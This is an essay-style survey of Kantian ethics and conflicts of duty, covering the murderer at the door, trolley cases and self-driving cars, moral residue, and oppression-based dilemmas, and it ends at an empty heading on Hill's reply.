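If grounds are bare facts, he has two: he promised, and she is hurt. These don't yet settle what he should do, because he still has to decide what each fact counts for and whether other facts are also grounds, such as that his friend has already put off buying the car twice.

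If grounds are provisional duties, he compares them. A broken leg matters more than a look at a used car, so he should help the cyclist. If the cyclist has a grazed knee and a friend is waiting for a lift to her own wedding, he should probably keep going. The answer changes somewhere between these cases, and he has no rule for determining where.

On Timmermann's reading, the man first has to classify the promise. If it is like a contract that his friend could enforce, helping the cyclist is morally impossible, and her need produces no obligation that could compete with the promise. If the promise is an ethical matter, two valid arguments apply to him, and he has to judge which is stronger. Timmermann thinks Kant trusted a virtuous person to get this right.

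The ranking in Kant's lectures leaves no such discretion. If keeping a promise is a narrow duty and helping is a wide one, the man must walk on to the garage, a conclusion few people would accept. A Kantian can plausibly reply that the promise had an unspoken condition, since nobody who agrees to look at a car means "even if I have to leave someone lying in the road". But someone then has to decide which unspoken conditions a promise contains, and it is hard to see how to do that without weighing the seriousness of the emergency against that of the appointment, which is the kind of weighing the ranking was supposed to replace.

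Rodríguez-González Barredo (2023), in *Can Kant tell us what to do?*, denies that either duty gives way. He argues that a wide duty requires people to strive for an end, even when circumstances prevent them from reaching it. On this view, the man should look for a way to serve both people, perhaps by flagging down a car and asking the driver to take a message to the garage. This is good advice, and people may forget it if they assume one duty must defeat the other, but the man still has to choose if no car comes.

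### Whether Kant's grounds are Ross's prima facie duties

W. D. Ross gave the classic account of provisional duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, returning kindnesses, making amends for wrongs and not injuring people, and called them prima facie duties. When more than one applies, a person has to study her situation until she forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one is more binding than the others, and that one is her actual duty. Ross compared prima facie duties to physical forces. Gravity and magnetism may pull a body in different directions, but its movement depends on all the forces together.

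Kant's grounds and duties form the same two levels as Ross's. Salam says Kant's idea would be equivalent to Ross's if Kant thought that no ground has absolute weight. He concludes that they are not equivalent, because Kant says in the lectures that some grounds always prevail. For Ross, enough harm to the cyclist can outweigh any promise.

Kant and Ross also differ about where these considerations come from. Ross thought there were several basic principles, which mature people could see to be true without proof. Kant derives every duty from the categorical imperative. He can therefore explain better than Ross why a need or a promise counts at all, but the derivation doesn't determine how much each one counts.

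Rodríguez-González Barredo objects to the whole comparison with Ross. He argues that duties for Kant express necessity, so they are either genuine or not duties at all, and a merely provisional duty makes no sense. He adds that Kant judges maxims, whereas Ross judges acts. The point about necessity is fair against interpreters who call Kant's grounds provisional *duties*. It is weaker against a comparison between Ross's prima facie duties and Kant's *grounds*, because Ross himself said that being a prima facie duty is "quite distinct" from being a duty proper. So Kant's grounds function much like Ross's prima facie duties, but they have a single source, and if the lectures are right, some of them can't be overridden by certain others.

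On either account, the losing consideration may still require something of the agent. Philosophy Now's *When Worlds moral and causal Collide* observes that a person who misses even a casual dinner date because of a more stringent duty owes her friend an explanation and an apology.

### Herman on conflict in deliberation

A person has to notice two grounds before she can compare them. This point is central to the American philosopher Barbara Herman's account in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993). As people grow up, they learn what she calls rules of moral salience, which they use to recognize what deserves moral attention. A child learns that other people's pain matters, and that the day of the week usually doesn't, long before she could test a maxim. The rules affect what she puts into her maxim, though they are not themselves duties. They also explain, as the bare-fact reading did not,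 why the broken leg is a ground and the weather is not.

In her 1990 paper "Obligation and Performance", Herman analyses conflict by separating what a person is obligated to will from what she manages to do. The man can't be at both the garage and the doctor's, so the two *performances* conflict. But he can take both the promise and the injury seriously in deciding what to do. If he helps the cyclist, the promise still means he should get word to his friend, and look at the car later if she still wants him to.

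Ranking grounds of obligation is different from adding up their weights. Herman's *Duty and Deontology* (2024) describes a weighing picture on which the obligation to keep a promise reflects the "emergent fact" that the reasons for keeping it defeat the competing reasons. In *Moral Literacy* (2007), by contrast, she argues that people may put those they care about ahead of strangers in dire need without seeing themselves as balancing the two claims. That may be true of a father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons instead of giving the money to famine relief, but it is much less convincing when the stranger is lying in the road in front of him.

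Hrubiznyi (2025), in *Herman vs. Kant*, worries that moral principles lose their consistency once people adapt them to many different contexts. But a maxim already includes the circumstances in which a person acts, so Kant's own theory allows for context. The rules of moral salience raise a more serious problem, because someone raised to ignore his servants' pain will notice fewer grounds of obligation and so face fewer conflicts than he should. If Herman is right, sound judgment depends on moral education, so people do not reach verdicts by reason alone, even if the moral law itself comes from reason.

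Barbara Herman's later work doesn't replace upbringing with a formula. A review of her book *The Moral Habitat* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her as working through cases of overlapping duties in careful detail.

### Ties and grounds that cannot be compared

Sometimes neither ground is stronger. In a case that Schmidt takes from the legal scholar Jan Joerden, a father can save either of his two drowning sons but not both. Joerden says that the father has two grounds of obligation but only one duty, which is to help. He can't have a duty to save both because he is unable to. This resembles Brink's answer to Sophie's case. The father must try to save one son, but he may choose either, even by tossing a coin.

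When two grounds are exactly equal, any small addition to one of them should break the tie, so the father should swim to the nearer son if that improves the chance of a rescue. But if the mother of Sartre's student became slightly lonelier, that would hardly settle whether he should stay with her or join the fight. So his grounds don't seem to be equal, and there may be no common scale for comparing them. If there is none, the rule that the stronger ground prevails can't decide between them.

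Kantians have ways to keep duties from conflicting even here. O'Neill and Timmermann leave some of these choices to the character of the person choosing. Andrea Esser says that when no choice is morally satisfactory, either is acceptable if the person acts with a good intention. These answers require the student to know that he is free to choose either option, but he may have overlooked something that makes one ground stronger.

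Some ignorance is easier to recognise. Salam describes a teacher who knows that exactly one of two students broke a school rule, but not which one. She has duties to punish the guilty, to spare the innocent and to punish only on the basis of a fair and reliable procedure, and every option violates at least one of them. The teacher knows what information would end her conflict, whereas the student in the earlier case doesn't know whether there is anything left for him to find out. Kant gives him no test for this, which leaves what Thomas Hill calls a gap.

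Salam rejects Kant's ranking and defends a weaker one, on which a perfect duty sometimes overrides an imperfect duty and the person is otherwise free to choose between them. This avoids the absurd result about the penny, but applying it requires judging which kind of case one is in. Kant can assure the man on his way to the garage that if he is right to help the cyclist, he has no duty to be there at six. But the man can use that assurance only after he has worked out whether he is right to help her.

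## Two hard cases: the murderer at the door and the runaway trolley

Two cases make it hard to believe Kant's claim that duties never collide. In one, a murderer asks a householder where her friend is hiding, and a lie may be the only way to save him. In the other, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. In both cases, a duty to save lives seems to conflict with another duty, not to lie in the first and not to kill in the second. Kant discussed the murderer but not the trolley, which became famous only in the twentieth century, so his readers have to work out what his theory implies about it.

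### Constant's objection and Kant's reply

The murderer example is much older than Kant. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, traces it to the Hebrew Bible and Xenophon, and says that by the 1790s it was a stock example in academic debates, much as trolley cases are now. Kant took it up only because the French politician Benjamin Constant provoked him. In a 1796 pamphlet, Constant wrote that a "German philosopher" would call it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend has taken refuge in our house.

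A German translation appeared the following year. According to Wood's (2012) introduction to *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)*, the translation's apparent editor, Karl Friedrich Cramer, added a note saying that Constant had meant Kant. Timmermann points out that Kant had not defended such a strict view in print before. Kant adopted it in the essay Wood introduces, which an older translation calls *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*.

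Constant argued that every duty corresponds to somebody's right. We therefore have a duty to tell the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. So the householder does not owe the murderer the truth.

Constant wanted to keep truthfulness as a principle, but he thought that a sound principle sometimes needs a "middle principle" before people can apply it. For example, the principle that laws bind only those who helped to make them works directly in a small community, but in a large country it also needs the principle that people can take part through representatives. Constant meant his condition about a right to the truth to make the duty of truthfulness workable in the same way.

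Kant replies that "a right to the truth" makes no sense, because truth is not a possession that one person can grant to another. People owe truthfulness, which means saying what they believe. He considers only a householder who cannot avoid answering yes or no. Timmermann suggests that the murderer is threatening to kill her too, which would explain why Kant never advises her to keep quiet.

Kant grants that she does not wrong the murderer by lying, since the murderer has no right to force an answer from her. But he thinks she wrongs humanity in general, because she does what she can to make people's statements untrustworthy, and contracts depend on trust in those statements. Kant allows middle principles that specify how to apply a rule, but not ones that make exceptions to it, since he thinks a rule with exceptions is no longer universal.

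Kant distinguishes harming the friend from wronging him. If the householder tells the truth and the murderer finds her friend, her answer harms the friend only by accident and does not wrong him, because he had no right to demand that she lie for him. Kant therefore sees no conflict of duties. The householder has a duty to be truthful, and Kant never weighs the danger to her friend against it as a ground of obligation.

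He also holds the liar responsible for the unlucky consequences of her lie. Suppose the friend has slipped out unnoticed, and the householder says he is not at home. The murderer turns back, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant says that people could justly accuse her of causing her friend's death, even in court, because if she had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. Yet if she tells the truth and the murderer finds her friend upstairs, Kant thinks the law can hold nothing against her.

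Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, offers an explanation of this asymmetry. A person who tells the truth lets others decide what to do with it, while a liar tries to control what they do and so takes responsibility for the result. This may explain why the liar bears more responsibility than she otherwise would. It explains less convincingly why the truthful householder bears none, since she knows what the murderer will decide.

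### A legal duty and an ethical duty

Kant's argument about contracts belongs to his philosophy of law. *Kant and the right to lie* (2011) explains that for Kant a lie can violate either of two duties, which rest on different principles: a duty of right, which concerns everyone's outward freedom under common laws, or an ethical duty that the liar has to herself. In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant gives the ethical argument that a liar misuses her ability to communicate her thoughts and throws away her dignity, whether or not the lie harms anyone. He sets this argument aside in a footnote to the 1797 essay because his subject there is law.

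The legal argument is weak. Timmermann calls it "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750. Courts can refuse to enforce a promise made at swordpoint without weakening ordinary contracts, so it is hard to see why a right to lie at swordpoint would weaken them. Kant would object that this makes an exception to the rule, but "be truthful unless someone is unjustly forcing you to answer" is also a rule everyone could follow.

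The ethical argument is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how lies affect contracts. People who read Kant as less strict about lying sometimes quote his early lectures, in which he allowed untruthful statements in some extreme cases. Timmermann replies that Kant at that time based truthfulness on a tacit agreement to exchange information, but by the 1790s regarded it as an absolute duty to oneself.

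*Kant on lying in extreme situations* (2023) defends the strict view on these ethical grounds. It treats truthfulness as a special case, since Kant leaves some room for exceptions to other duties. The argument starts with the inner lie, in which a person deceives herself about why she is acting. Virtue requires her to examine her motives honestly, so each inner lie undermines her virtue. The article then uses Kant's doubts about self-knowledge to extend the argument to spoken lies. People tend to disguise selfish motives as moral ones, so the householder cannot be sure that she is lying for her friend's sake rather than out of fear.

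But the same doubt arises if she tells the truth. She may be doing so to protect herself from an armed man while believing that her motive is honesty. Kant's view of self-deception gives her a reason to distrust her motives whatever she says, so it does not favour the truthful answer.

### Kantian arguments for lying

Korsgaard argues that Kant's formulas lead to different conclusions about lying to the murderer. In her version of the universal-law test, an action passes if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone in the same circumstances did it. Most lies fail for the same reason as the borrower's false promise. But Korsgaard imagines a murderer who hides his intentions and thinks the householder takes him for an ordinary visitor. He would expect a truthful answer even if everyone lied to disguised murderers, so the householder's lie would still work and passes the test.

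Korsgaard reads the humanity formula as forbidding us to treat people in ways they cannot possibly agree to, which makes every lie wrong, including the lie to the murderer. He cannot agree to it, whatever he would like, because it deceives him only if he does not know about it. Similarly, a lender who sees through a false promise and hands over the money anyway has given a present, not accepted the promise.

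Korsgaard concludes that the humanity formula sets out how people should treat each other in an ideal community, and that Kant asked too much by telling them to act as if they already lived in one. She proposes a two-level theory, modelled on John Rawls's distinction between principles for a just society and principles for dealing with injustice. The ideal remains a goal, but people need special principles when they face evil. Once the lie is permissible, Korsgaard thinks the householder has two reasons to tell it: a wide duty to help her friend, and a duty to herself not to let a murderer use her honesty as his tool.

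The difficulty is that the permission to lie depends on the murderer's disguise. Korsgaard accepts that if murderers announced themselves, a universal practice of lying to them might no longer work. Yet in the versions of the story that Timmermann quotes from Kant's time, the pursuer storms in with his sword drawn. Timmermann asks why people should be allowed to lie to a murderer who deceives them but not to one who is honest. It would be odd if the friend's life depended on that difference. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the universal-law test forbids lying even to the disguised murderer.

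Korsgaard's test also permits a lie that has nothing to do with an evil as grave as murder. In her example, a philanthropist pretends to be conducting a survey to find suitable people to give money to. A woman who knows what he is doing lies about her circumstances to get some of the money. Korsgaard accepts that her argument cannot show that this lie is impermissible, though she thinks there is no moral reason to tell it.

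Korsgaard's remarks on self-defence offer a better answer to the armed murderer. She compares lying to a liar with meeting force with force, and she treats coercion and deception as parallel wrongs. A man who demands an answer at swordpoint is using force, so the householder could say that her lie resists it. This argument works whether or not he hides his intentions. Kant said in his lectures that in such a situation "my lie is a weapon of defense", but that was before he came to regard truthfulness as absolute.

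Cholbi (2009), in *The murderer at the door*, goes further and argues that Kantian ethics can require the lie. If the duty to preserve one's own life can require a person to lie to an unjust attacker who threatens her, he argues, she can have the same duty to lie when the attacker threatens another innocent person. On this argument, saving the friend is more than an optional kindness. But Kant also regards truthfulness as a duty to oneself, so Cholbi needs a reason why self-preservation should take priority over it, and Kant's texts give little support for that priority.

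### Schmidt's case against turning the trolley

Lying has a special place in Kant's ethics, so the case of the murderer may be a poor guide to other emergencies. The trolley case, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot made famous in 1967, doesn't involve lying. Her driver can only steer from one narrow track, where five people are working, to another, where one person is working. Foot thought that the duty not to harm people generally outweighs the duty to help them. But she described the driver's choice as between killing five and killing one, and concluded that he should kill as few as possible.

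In 1985, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander standing next to a switch. The bystander did not start the trolley, so if she leaves the switch alone, she lets five people die but does not kill them. Foot's principle would forbid her to pull it. Thomson thought at the time that pulling it was permissible, though she later changed her mind.

Schmidt, in her chapter of Kim and Schönecker's volume, argues that Kant would forbid both the driver and the bystander to turn the trolley. Her main argument has three premises:

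1. Anyone who turns the trolley kills the one person, and there is a narrow duty not to kill innocent people.
2. Anyone who leaves it alone does not kill the five, but only fails to save them, and saving people is a wide duty.
3. A wide duty never requires a person to violate a narrow one.

The third premise is the priority that Salam finds unsupported. The first has good evidence in Kant's texts. Kant discusses a shipwrecked man who can survive only by pushing someone else off a floating plank. He says no court could punish the man for doing so, but it would still be wrong. If a man may not kill an innocent person to save his own life, it is hard to see how a bystander in no danger could be permitted to kill one.

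Some philosophers would deny that the bystander kills anyone in the relevant sense. They appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which says, roughly, that an act with a bad side effect can be permissible if the person does not intend the harm or use it as a means, and achieves enough good to justify it. Schmidt answers that Kant never uses this doctrine in his published works. She adds that he would reject its last condition, because human dignity cannot be added up to make five people worth more than one.

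She applies this even to rescues that require no killing. Suppose a woman on a yacht can reach five people in distress to the north or ten to the south, but not both groups. On Schmidt's reading, Kant would permit her to save the ten but not require it. Timmermann also thinks Kantians should not count lives, but he would have the woman hold a lottery in which each endangered person has an equal chance of winning. If one of the ten wins, she sails south and can then save the other nine too.

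### Whether doing nothing can be killing

Schmidt's second premise is the most disputed. It seems plausible for the bystander, but Foot and Thomson both think a driver who fails to turn his trolley kills the five. Schmidt compares the driver to a careful, sober motorist who hits and kills a boy on a bicycle because the boy shoots into the road and leaves him no chance to swerve. Nobody would say the motorist killed the boy in a morally relevant sense. The trolley driver did not want anyone to die either, and it is not his fault that the trolley is out of control.

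But the motorist could not avoid the boy, whereas the driver can avoid the five. Schmidt replies that this makes no difference, because the driver may not turn the trolley and so has no permissible alternative. This looks circular, because her proof that the driver may not turn depends on the claim that doing nothing isn't killing, and here she defends that claim by assuming that he may not turn.

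If the other track were empty and the driver sat still and ran over five people, most of us would say that he had killed them. A worker on the other track may give the driver an excellent reason not to turn, but it is not obvious that his presence changes what the driver does to the five.

Schmidt also argues for her description from Kant's claim that duties cannot conflict. If the choice were between two killings, the driver would violate a narrow duty whatever he did, so she infers that a Kantian cannot describe the choice that way. Her inference holds if Kant's claim is true, but someone who doubts the claim will see the driver as a possible counterexample.

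The universal-law test does not settle whether to pull the switch. Schmidt finds no contradiction in willing that everyone leave the switch alone to avoid killing one innocent person. But she admits that she also finds no convincing contradiction in willing that everyone pull it to save five. If both maxims pass, the test permits either choice, and the prohibition on pulling the switch has to come from the narrow duty not to kill.

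### Kleingeld on using people as means

Pauline Kleingeld reaches a different conclusion in "A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem" (2020). She starts from the humanity formula and asks what part the one person plays in the bystander's reasoning. The bystander wants to save five people by sending the trolley away from them. This plan does not require anyone on the other track and would go better if that track were empty, so the bystander can turn the trolley without using the one person as a means.

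By contrast, someone who pushes a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body does use him, because the plan cannot work without him. Kleingeld can therefore explain why many people would pull the switch but not push the man.

*Can Kant tell us what to do?* objects that the bystander does use the one person, because causing his death is her means of minimising the number of deaths. This seems mistaken, since her plan would still succeed if he jumped clear, and nobody would die. Schmidt, who opposes turning the trolley, agrees that the bystander doesn't use the one person directly as a mere means in the ordinary case.

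Kleingeld's approach is more vulnerable when the side track loops back toward the five. In Thomson's version of this case, only the body of the heavy man on the loop can stop the trolley. Kleingeld says that the bystander may still turn the trolley without using him as a means, if she reasons about the choice as one between saving fewer lives and saving more. Schmidt objects that someone on the footbridge could describe her choice the same way, as one between letting the trolley go on and pushing the man and saving five. If leaving the man's role out of the maxim is enough to make the act permissible, the humanity formula forbids very little. Otherwise, Kleingeld needs another reason to permit turning the trolley on the loop.

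Even if Kleingeld is right that the bystander in the ordinary case does not use the one person as a means, this does not by itself show that she may turn the trolley. Suppose a driver rushing five patients to hospital finds a man lying unconscious on a narrow road. If she drives over him, she does not use him as a means, since she would reach the hospital faster if he were not there. Yet driving over him seems plainly wrong. Schmidt makes the related point that the humanity formula also requires respect for each person's dignity.

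### Striving to save everyone

In *Can Kant tell us what to do?*, Rodríguez-González Barredo argues that Kantian ethics cannot decide the trolley case as philosophers usually present it. He considers two maxims the bystander could act on, which are to save the larger group even though this kills the smaller one, or to leave the larger group to die so as not to kill the smaller. He argues that rational beings cannot will the destruction of other rational beings, which excludes the first maxim. But as with the promise and the injured cyclist, he denies that either duty gives way to the other. He therefore excludes the second maxim too, because it gives up a duty toward the people left to die.

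Rodríguez-González Barredo also rejects David Cummiskey's argument that Kant's respect for rational beings supports sacrificing a few to save more, because he thinks Kant asks what every rational being could accept rather than how many of them will survive.

The only maxim left is "I shall strive to save everyone", and what counts as striving depends on details missing from the usual story. The agent might turn the trolley in the hope that the five will shout a warning to the one, or leave it and call someone who can help.

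However, the argument excludes too many maxims. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it must give it to one of them. Her maxim will be something like "I will treat this patient, although the other will die", which explicitly allows a death. If no acceptable maxim can allow a death, she can't have one that honestly describes what she is doing. Wanting to save both patients is admirable, but it doesn't settle whom she should treat. Similarly, if nobody can help, the bystander has a duty to strive but no answer about whether to throw the switch.

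Requiring the bystander to strive avoids a dilemma in the strict sense, because the bystander can always strive. But *Can Kant tell us what to do?* also says that situations of unavoidable harm are "always somehow wrong", which comes close to conceding that moral dilemmas exist, as Kant denied.

None of the three answers requires Kant to accept that duties collide. Schmidt describes a choice between killing and failing to save, so the bystander can fulfil her only strict duty by leaving the switch alone. Kleingeld describes a choice between saving more lives and saving fewer, and the bystander can turn the trolley without using anyone. Rodríguez-González Barredo describes a duty to strive, which the bystander can fulfil whatever happens. But if the driver has to kill either one person or five, as Foot thought, he violates a narrow duty either way. Kantians who reject that description on the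 grounds that duties cannot conflict are assuming the no-conflict thesis, so they cannot use the case as evidence for it. The bystander also cannot work out from the thesis which description to use, and her answer depends on that.

### What Schmidt concludes for self-driving cars

Schmidt applies her conclusion to fully autonomous vehicles. She argues that a Kantian programmer may not make a car steer around a group of people if it would then hit a smaller group or a single person. People's ages and health make no difference, since everyone has the same dignity. Schmidt claims only that Kant's ethics implies this, not that it is the right way to program cars.

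She thinks the programmer is more like the bystander than the driver, because neither the programmer nor the bystander started the vehicle or steered it into danger. But she thinks the comparison makes no difference, since on her view neither the driver nor the bystander kills the five by doing nothing. The comparison matters more to anyone who thinks the driver does kill them. A manufacturer sends the car onto the road and determines how it will behave there, which seems different from happening to stand next to a switch.

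Schmidt also thinks it doesn't matter that the programmer decides long before any accident. But the timing affects her argument that the one person is not in danger until somebody thinks of turning the trolley. When the programmer writes the rule, nobody is in front of the car. Any pedestrian might later be alone on the pavement or part of the group in the road, and each might be safer overall if cars are programmed to hit as few people as possible.

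This does not show that a Kantian should accept such a rule, because the car would still swerve into someone it would otherwise have missed. But the programmer cannot defend Schmidt's rule just by saying that the single pedestrian was safe to begin with. Wright, in the same volume, proposes that public law settle such conflicts. The programmer would then at least not have to decide alone whose description of the accident is correct.

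## Guilt, gaps and unavoidable wrongdoing

A trolley driver who steers onto the right track still feels responsible for a death. Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for the guilt, regret or duty to make amends that remains after someone makes the best available choice. Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus took residue as evidence that in some situations every available option is wrong. If they were right, Kant was mistaken to say that duties never conflict, and redescribing the options won't remove the conflict.

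### What Sophie's guilt proves

In Styron's novel, Sophie gives up her daughter and never forgives herself. She would have felt the same about her son, and if she had felt nothing, most readers would think there was something wrong with her. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, sets out the argument that philosophers build on such reactions. Applied to Sophie, it runs:

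1. Sophie can save either child but not both.
2. Whichever child she saves, it is rational for her to reproach herself.
3. Self-reproach is rational only if she has acted wrongly.
4. So she acts wrongly whichever child she saves.

People who deny that dilemmas exist usually attack step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Edmund Santurri, in which an army medic can save a soldier's life only by amputating his leg without enough anaesthetic. She will bitterly regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. Regret can hurt as much as guilt, but only guilt includes the belief that one has done wrong. Anyone who says that Sophie should feel guilt, and not just terrible regret, has therefore already assumed the conclusion of the argument.

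Making amends is no better as evidence of wrongdoing. Simon Blackburn imagines a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda. The coach has done Belinda no wrong, but will probably still talk to her and give her some tips.

Even guilt can be a decent reaction in someone who has done nothing wrong. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Bill is driving through a snowy village, within the speed limit and with the right of way, when a seven-year-old on a sled slides under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen him coming. He feels guilty anyway, and a friend might tell him he shouldn't. But if Bill announced that it wasn't his fault and that he owed the parents no apology, people would find him cold, even if both claims were true.

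So guilt can be appropriate because it reflects well on the person who feels it or because the belief it contains is true. Readers' reactions to Sophie show that her guilt reflects well on her, but they don't show that the belief it contains is true. Step 3 is plausible only if "rational" means that the belief is true.

Kant's vocabulary allows for this distinction. According to *Kant on Remorse, Conversion and the Descent into the Hell of Self-Cognition*, Kant uses the noun *Reue* at least 40 times, in a sense broader than the English "remorse", and distinguishes a specifically moral kind. A Kantian can therefore expect Sophie to regret what happened without expecting her to judge herself guilty.

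Cholbi accepts the objections to step 3, but he thinks both sides fail to explain why Sophie reproaches *herself*. If she really had no way of doing right, she might just as well feel relieved about that. If one choice was better and she missed it, that needn't reflect badly on her either, just as failing to prove a very hard theorem doesn't reflect badly on a mathematician.

Cholbi's own explanation is that the absence of dilemmas is what Kant called a regulative ideal, an assumption that guides an inquiry although nobody knows it to be true. Scientists looking for a unified theory of nature assume that there is one to find, and people deliberating about a moral conflict likewise assume that it has an answer. When it seems to have none, they worry that they have failed morality, and because they think of its demands as their own, they feel they have also failed themselves. He leaves open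 whether dilemmas exist.

This may describe a hospital manager lying awake over a hard decision. It fits Sophie less well, since she is tormented by her daughter's death and her own part in it, not by a worry about the limits of practical reason. Cholbi is more convincing about onlookers, who may have a view about which option was better but owe Sophie sympathy rather than a verdict. Hardly anyone would blame her if she had picked the wrong child.

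### Donagan's promises and Hill's objection

The philosopher Alan Donagan thought that people could get into moral dilemmas only through their own fault. In *The Theory of Morality* (1977), he treats moral rules as absolute and explains apparent exceptions as unstated conditions within each rule. He thought that in a sound system of such rules, a dilemma can arise only for someone who has already broken one of them, such as a man who makes two promises that he knows he can't both keep. Donagan found support for this view in Thomas Aquinas.

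Suppose a landlord promises the same flat to two families, for the same day, because he wants both deposits. On moving day he must break his promise to one of them. Donagan does not count this against the rules, because they forbade the second promise and the landlord would not face the conflict if he had obeyed them.

A Kantian might find this attractive. If a person's duty is whatever a perfect will would do in her place, the landlord's duty on moving day is hard to determine, because a perfect will would never have promised the flat twice.

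Thomas Hill, an American Kantian, objects that the landlord still has to do something with the keys. He thinks Kantian principles should guide everyone who deliberates, guilty or innocent, to a choice that involves no *further* wrongdoing. Johnson, in a McMaster University thesis, traces this to the idea that a duty is a command of reason. Hill thinks it makes no sense for reason to direct the landlord to "refuse to take any of your available options, including doing nothing", so the landlord must have a permissible option on moving day. Hill can still say that the landlord did wrong when he made the second promise, and that the family he turns away may demand compensation for it.

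Donagan's exception is also hard to reconcile with the proofs against dilemmas in deontic logic. Those proofs take no account of how a person got into her situation, so if they work at all, they also rule out dilemmas that result from her own wrongdoing. Johnson makes a similar objection to Terrance McConnell, who allows for the same exception. A second landlord could have the same keys and face the same two families because his assistant promised the flat to one of them without telling him. It is hard to see why the dishonest landlord cannot avoid wrongdoing when the unlucky one can. Johnson suspects that McConnell wants a world in which a careful person can always avoid wrongdoing.

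Donagan could answer that a moral system only has to keep people out of dilemmas if they obey it all their lives. But this doesn't help the landlord decide what to do with the keys. People often have to deal with the results of their earlier mistakes, so a moral theory meant for them needs Hill's answer.

### Why Hill leaves gaps

Hill rejects moral dilemmas but accepts that Kantian ethics has gaps and does not settle what to do in some tragic cases.

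The humanity formula explains why. Kant says in the *Groundwork* that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas a person has dignity and therefore has no equivalent. If Sophie had to choose between two paintings, she could save the more valuable one and be sorry about the other. She can't do that with her children, because their values can't be weighed against each other. Nor does the number of people settle whom to save, which is why Schmidt's woman on the yacht has no duty to sail toward the larger group.

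An extra rule, such as "save the younger child" or "save the more gifted one", could close the gap in Sophie's case. Hill doesn't think a theory is necessarily better for having no gaps, and here closing the gap would plainly make the theory worse, because the rule would rank the two children, which the humanity formula forbids.

The humanity formula raises a different problem when a Kantian combines it with strict prohibitions. Hill recognizes that together they sometimes seem to condemn every option. On Johnson's account, a Kantian should then assume either that a permissible option remains or that the principles need amending. This in effect makes the no-conflict thesis a rule for revising principles. Someone who accepts it can never treat a hard case as evidence that dilemmas exist, and will conclude instead that a principle was badly stated.

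Sophie's case shows how such a revision might go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a prohibition dilemma, because morality seems to forbid every option. Sartre's student faces an obligation dilemma, where morality seems to require more than one option. Brink's answer is that Sophie ought to save one child or the other. That kind of answer sounds natural for a swimmer who finds two people drowning, but much worse if Sophie's options are to hand a murderer her daughter or her son.

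She could also refuse to choose. If naming a child would make her an accomplice to murder, a Kantian who always puts narrow duties above wide ones might have to recommend refusing, and then both children die. Allowing her to name a child who would have died anyway removes the prohibition, but because this is true of both children, it leaves a gap in the theory, which still doesn't tell her which child to name.

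### Hay, Frye and Tessman on oppression

Carol Hay thinks Kantians should go further than Hill and accept dilemmas. Her narrow reading of Kant's paragraph on colliding duties is meant to show that they can. In *Kant on Moral Dilemmas*, she also argues for accepting dilemmas on political grounds, because people who are already vulnerable are especially likely to face them. Philosophers have mostly asked what dilemmas imply for moral theory or for the person who faces one, but Hay thinks it matters just as much who faces them and how often.

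She draws on the American feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye, whose essay *Oppression* appeared in her 1983 book *The Politics of Reality*. Frye describes a "double bind", in which people have very few options and "all of them expose one to penalty, censure or deprivation". For example, others often expect oppressed people to smile and be cheerful. Complying signals that they accept their situation, but if they refuse, others see them as bitter or dangerous, and they may lose their jobs.

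Frye compares oppression to a birdcage. Inspecting one wire at a time will never show why the bird doesn't fly around it, but looking at the whole cage shows it at once. Standard dilemmas, such as the guard and the trolley, are freak events that a philosopher can examine separately. The binds Frye describes are neither accidental nor occasional, so examining them one at a time would miss what produces them.

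However, Frye mostly describes suffering, not wrongdoing. Someone who will suffer whatever she does may still have an option that isn't wrong. To show that there is a moral dilemma, Hay needs binds in which every option violates a duty. Frye helps by listing the demands of self-respect and responsibilities to others among the pressures on women.

A waitress may have to smile at a customer's insults to keep the job she needs to feed her children. Kant thought servility violates a duty to oneself, but the waitress also has a duty to her children. The dispute is over whether both duties bind her at that moment. On Timmermann's reading of Kant, at most one of them does.

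Lisa Tessman, another American philosopher, gives a reason to think that both can. In *Moral Failure* (2016), a reply to critics of her book of that name, she distinguishes negotiable from non-negotiable requirements. A negotiable requirement lapses when it loses out to another, and something else can make up for it. A casual lunch date, for example, lapses when a friend falls ill. A non-negotiable requirement concerns something that nobody can replace or compensate for, and it stays binding even when nobody can fulfil it. People in this position recognise that they must do something they can't do.

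Tessman and Hill start from much the same thought, that nothing can make up for the loss of Sophie's daughter. Hill concludes that no comparison can settle which child Sophie should save. Tessman holds that saving the son does not release Sophie from what she owed her daughter. They disagree about whether morality can require the impossible, in this case saving both children.

Hay can't easily borrow Tessman's reasons for saying that morality can require the impossible. Tessman relies on psychological research suggesting that people make most moral judgments by quick, emotional intuition and reason about them afterwards. She says that only intuition can yield an impossible requirement, because "ought implies can" rules one out in the reasoning deontologists describe. She also denies that there are moral facts independent of us, and holds that people construct morality out of what they value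 and treat as authoritative, so it need not be consistent. A Kantian who thinks that duties come from reason can accept very little of this. The duty to strive in *Can Kant tell us what to do?* stays closer to Kant, but it doesn't produce dilemmas in the strict sense.

Relying on intuition is also risky, as Tessman admits, because ideology can shape intuitions and groups can come to treat the wrong things as sacred. The review of *Moral Failure* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses her example of a conflict between basic health care for all and expensive life-prolonging technology. If both are non-negotiable and a government can pay for only one, it fails whichever it funds. It would be strange if the government could have avoided failing just because its citizens had grown up expecting less.

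### Hill's reply

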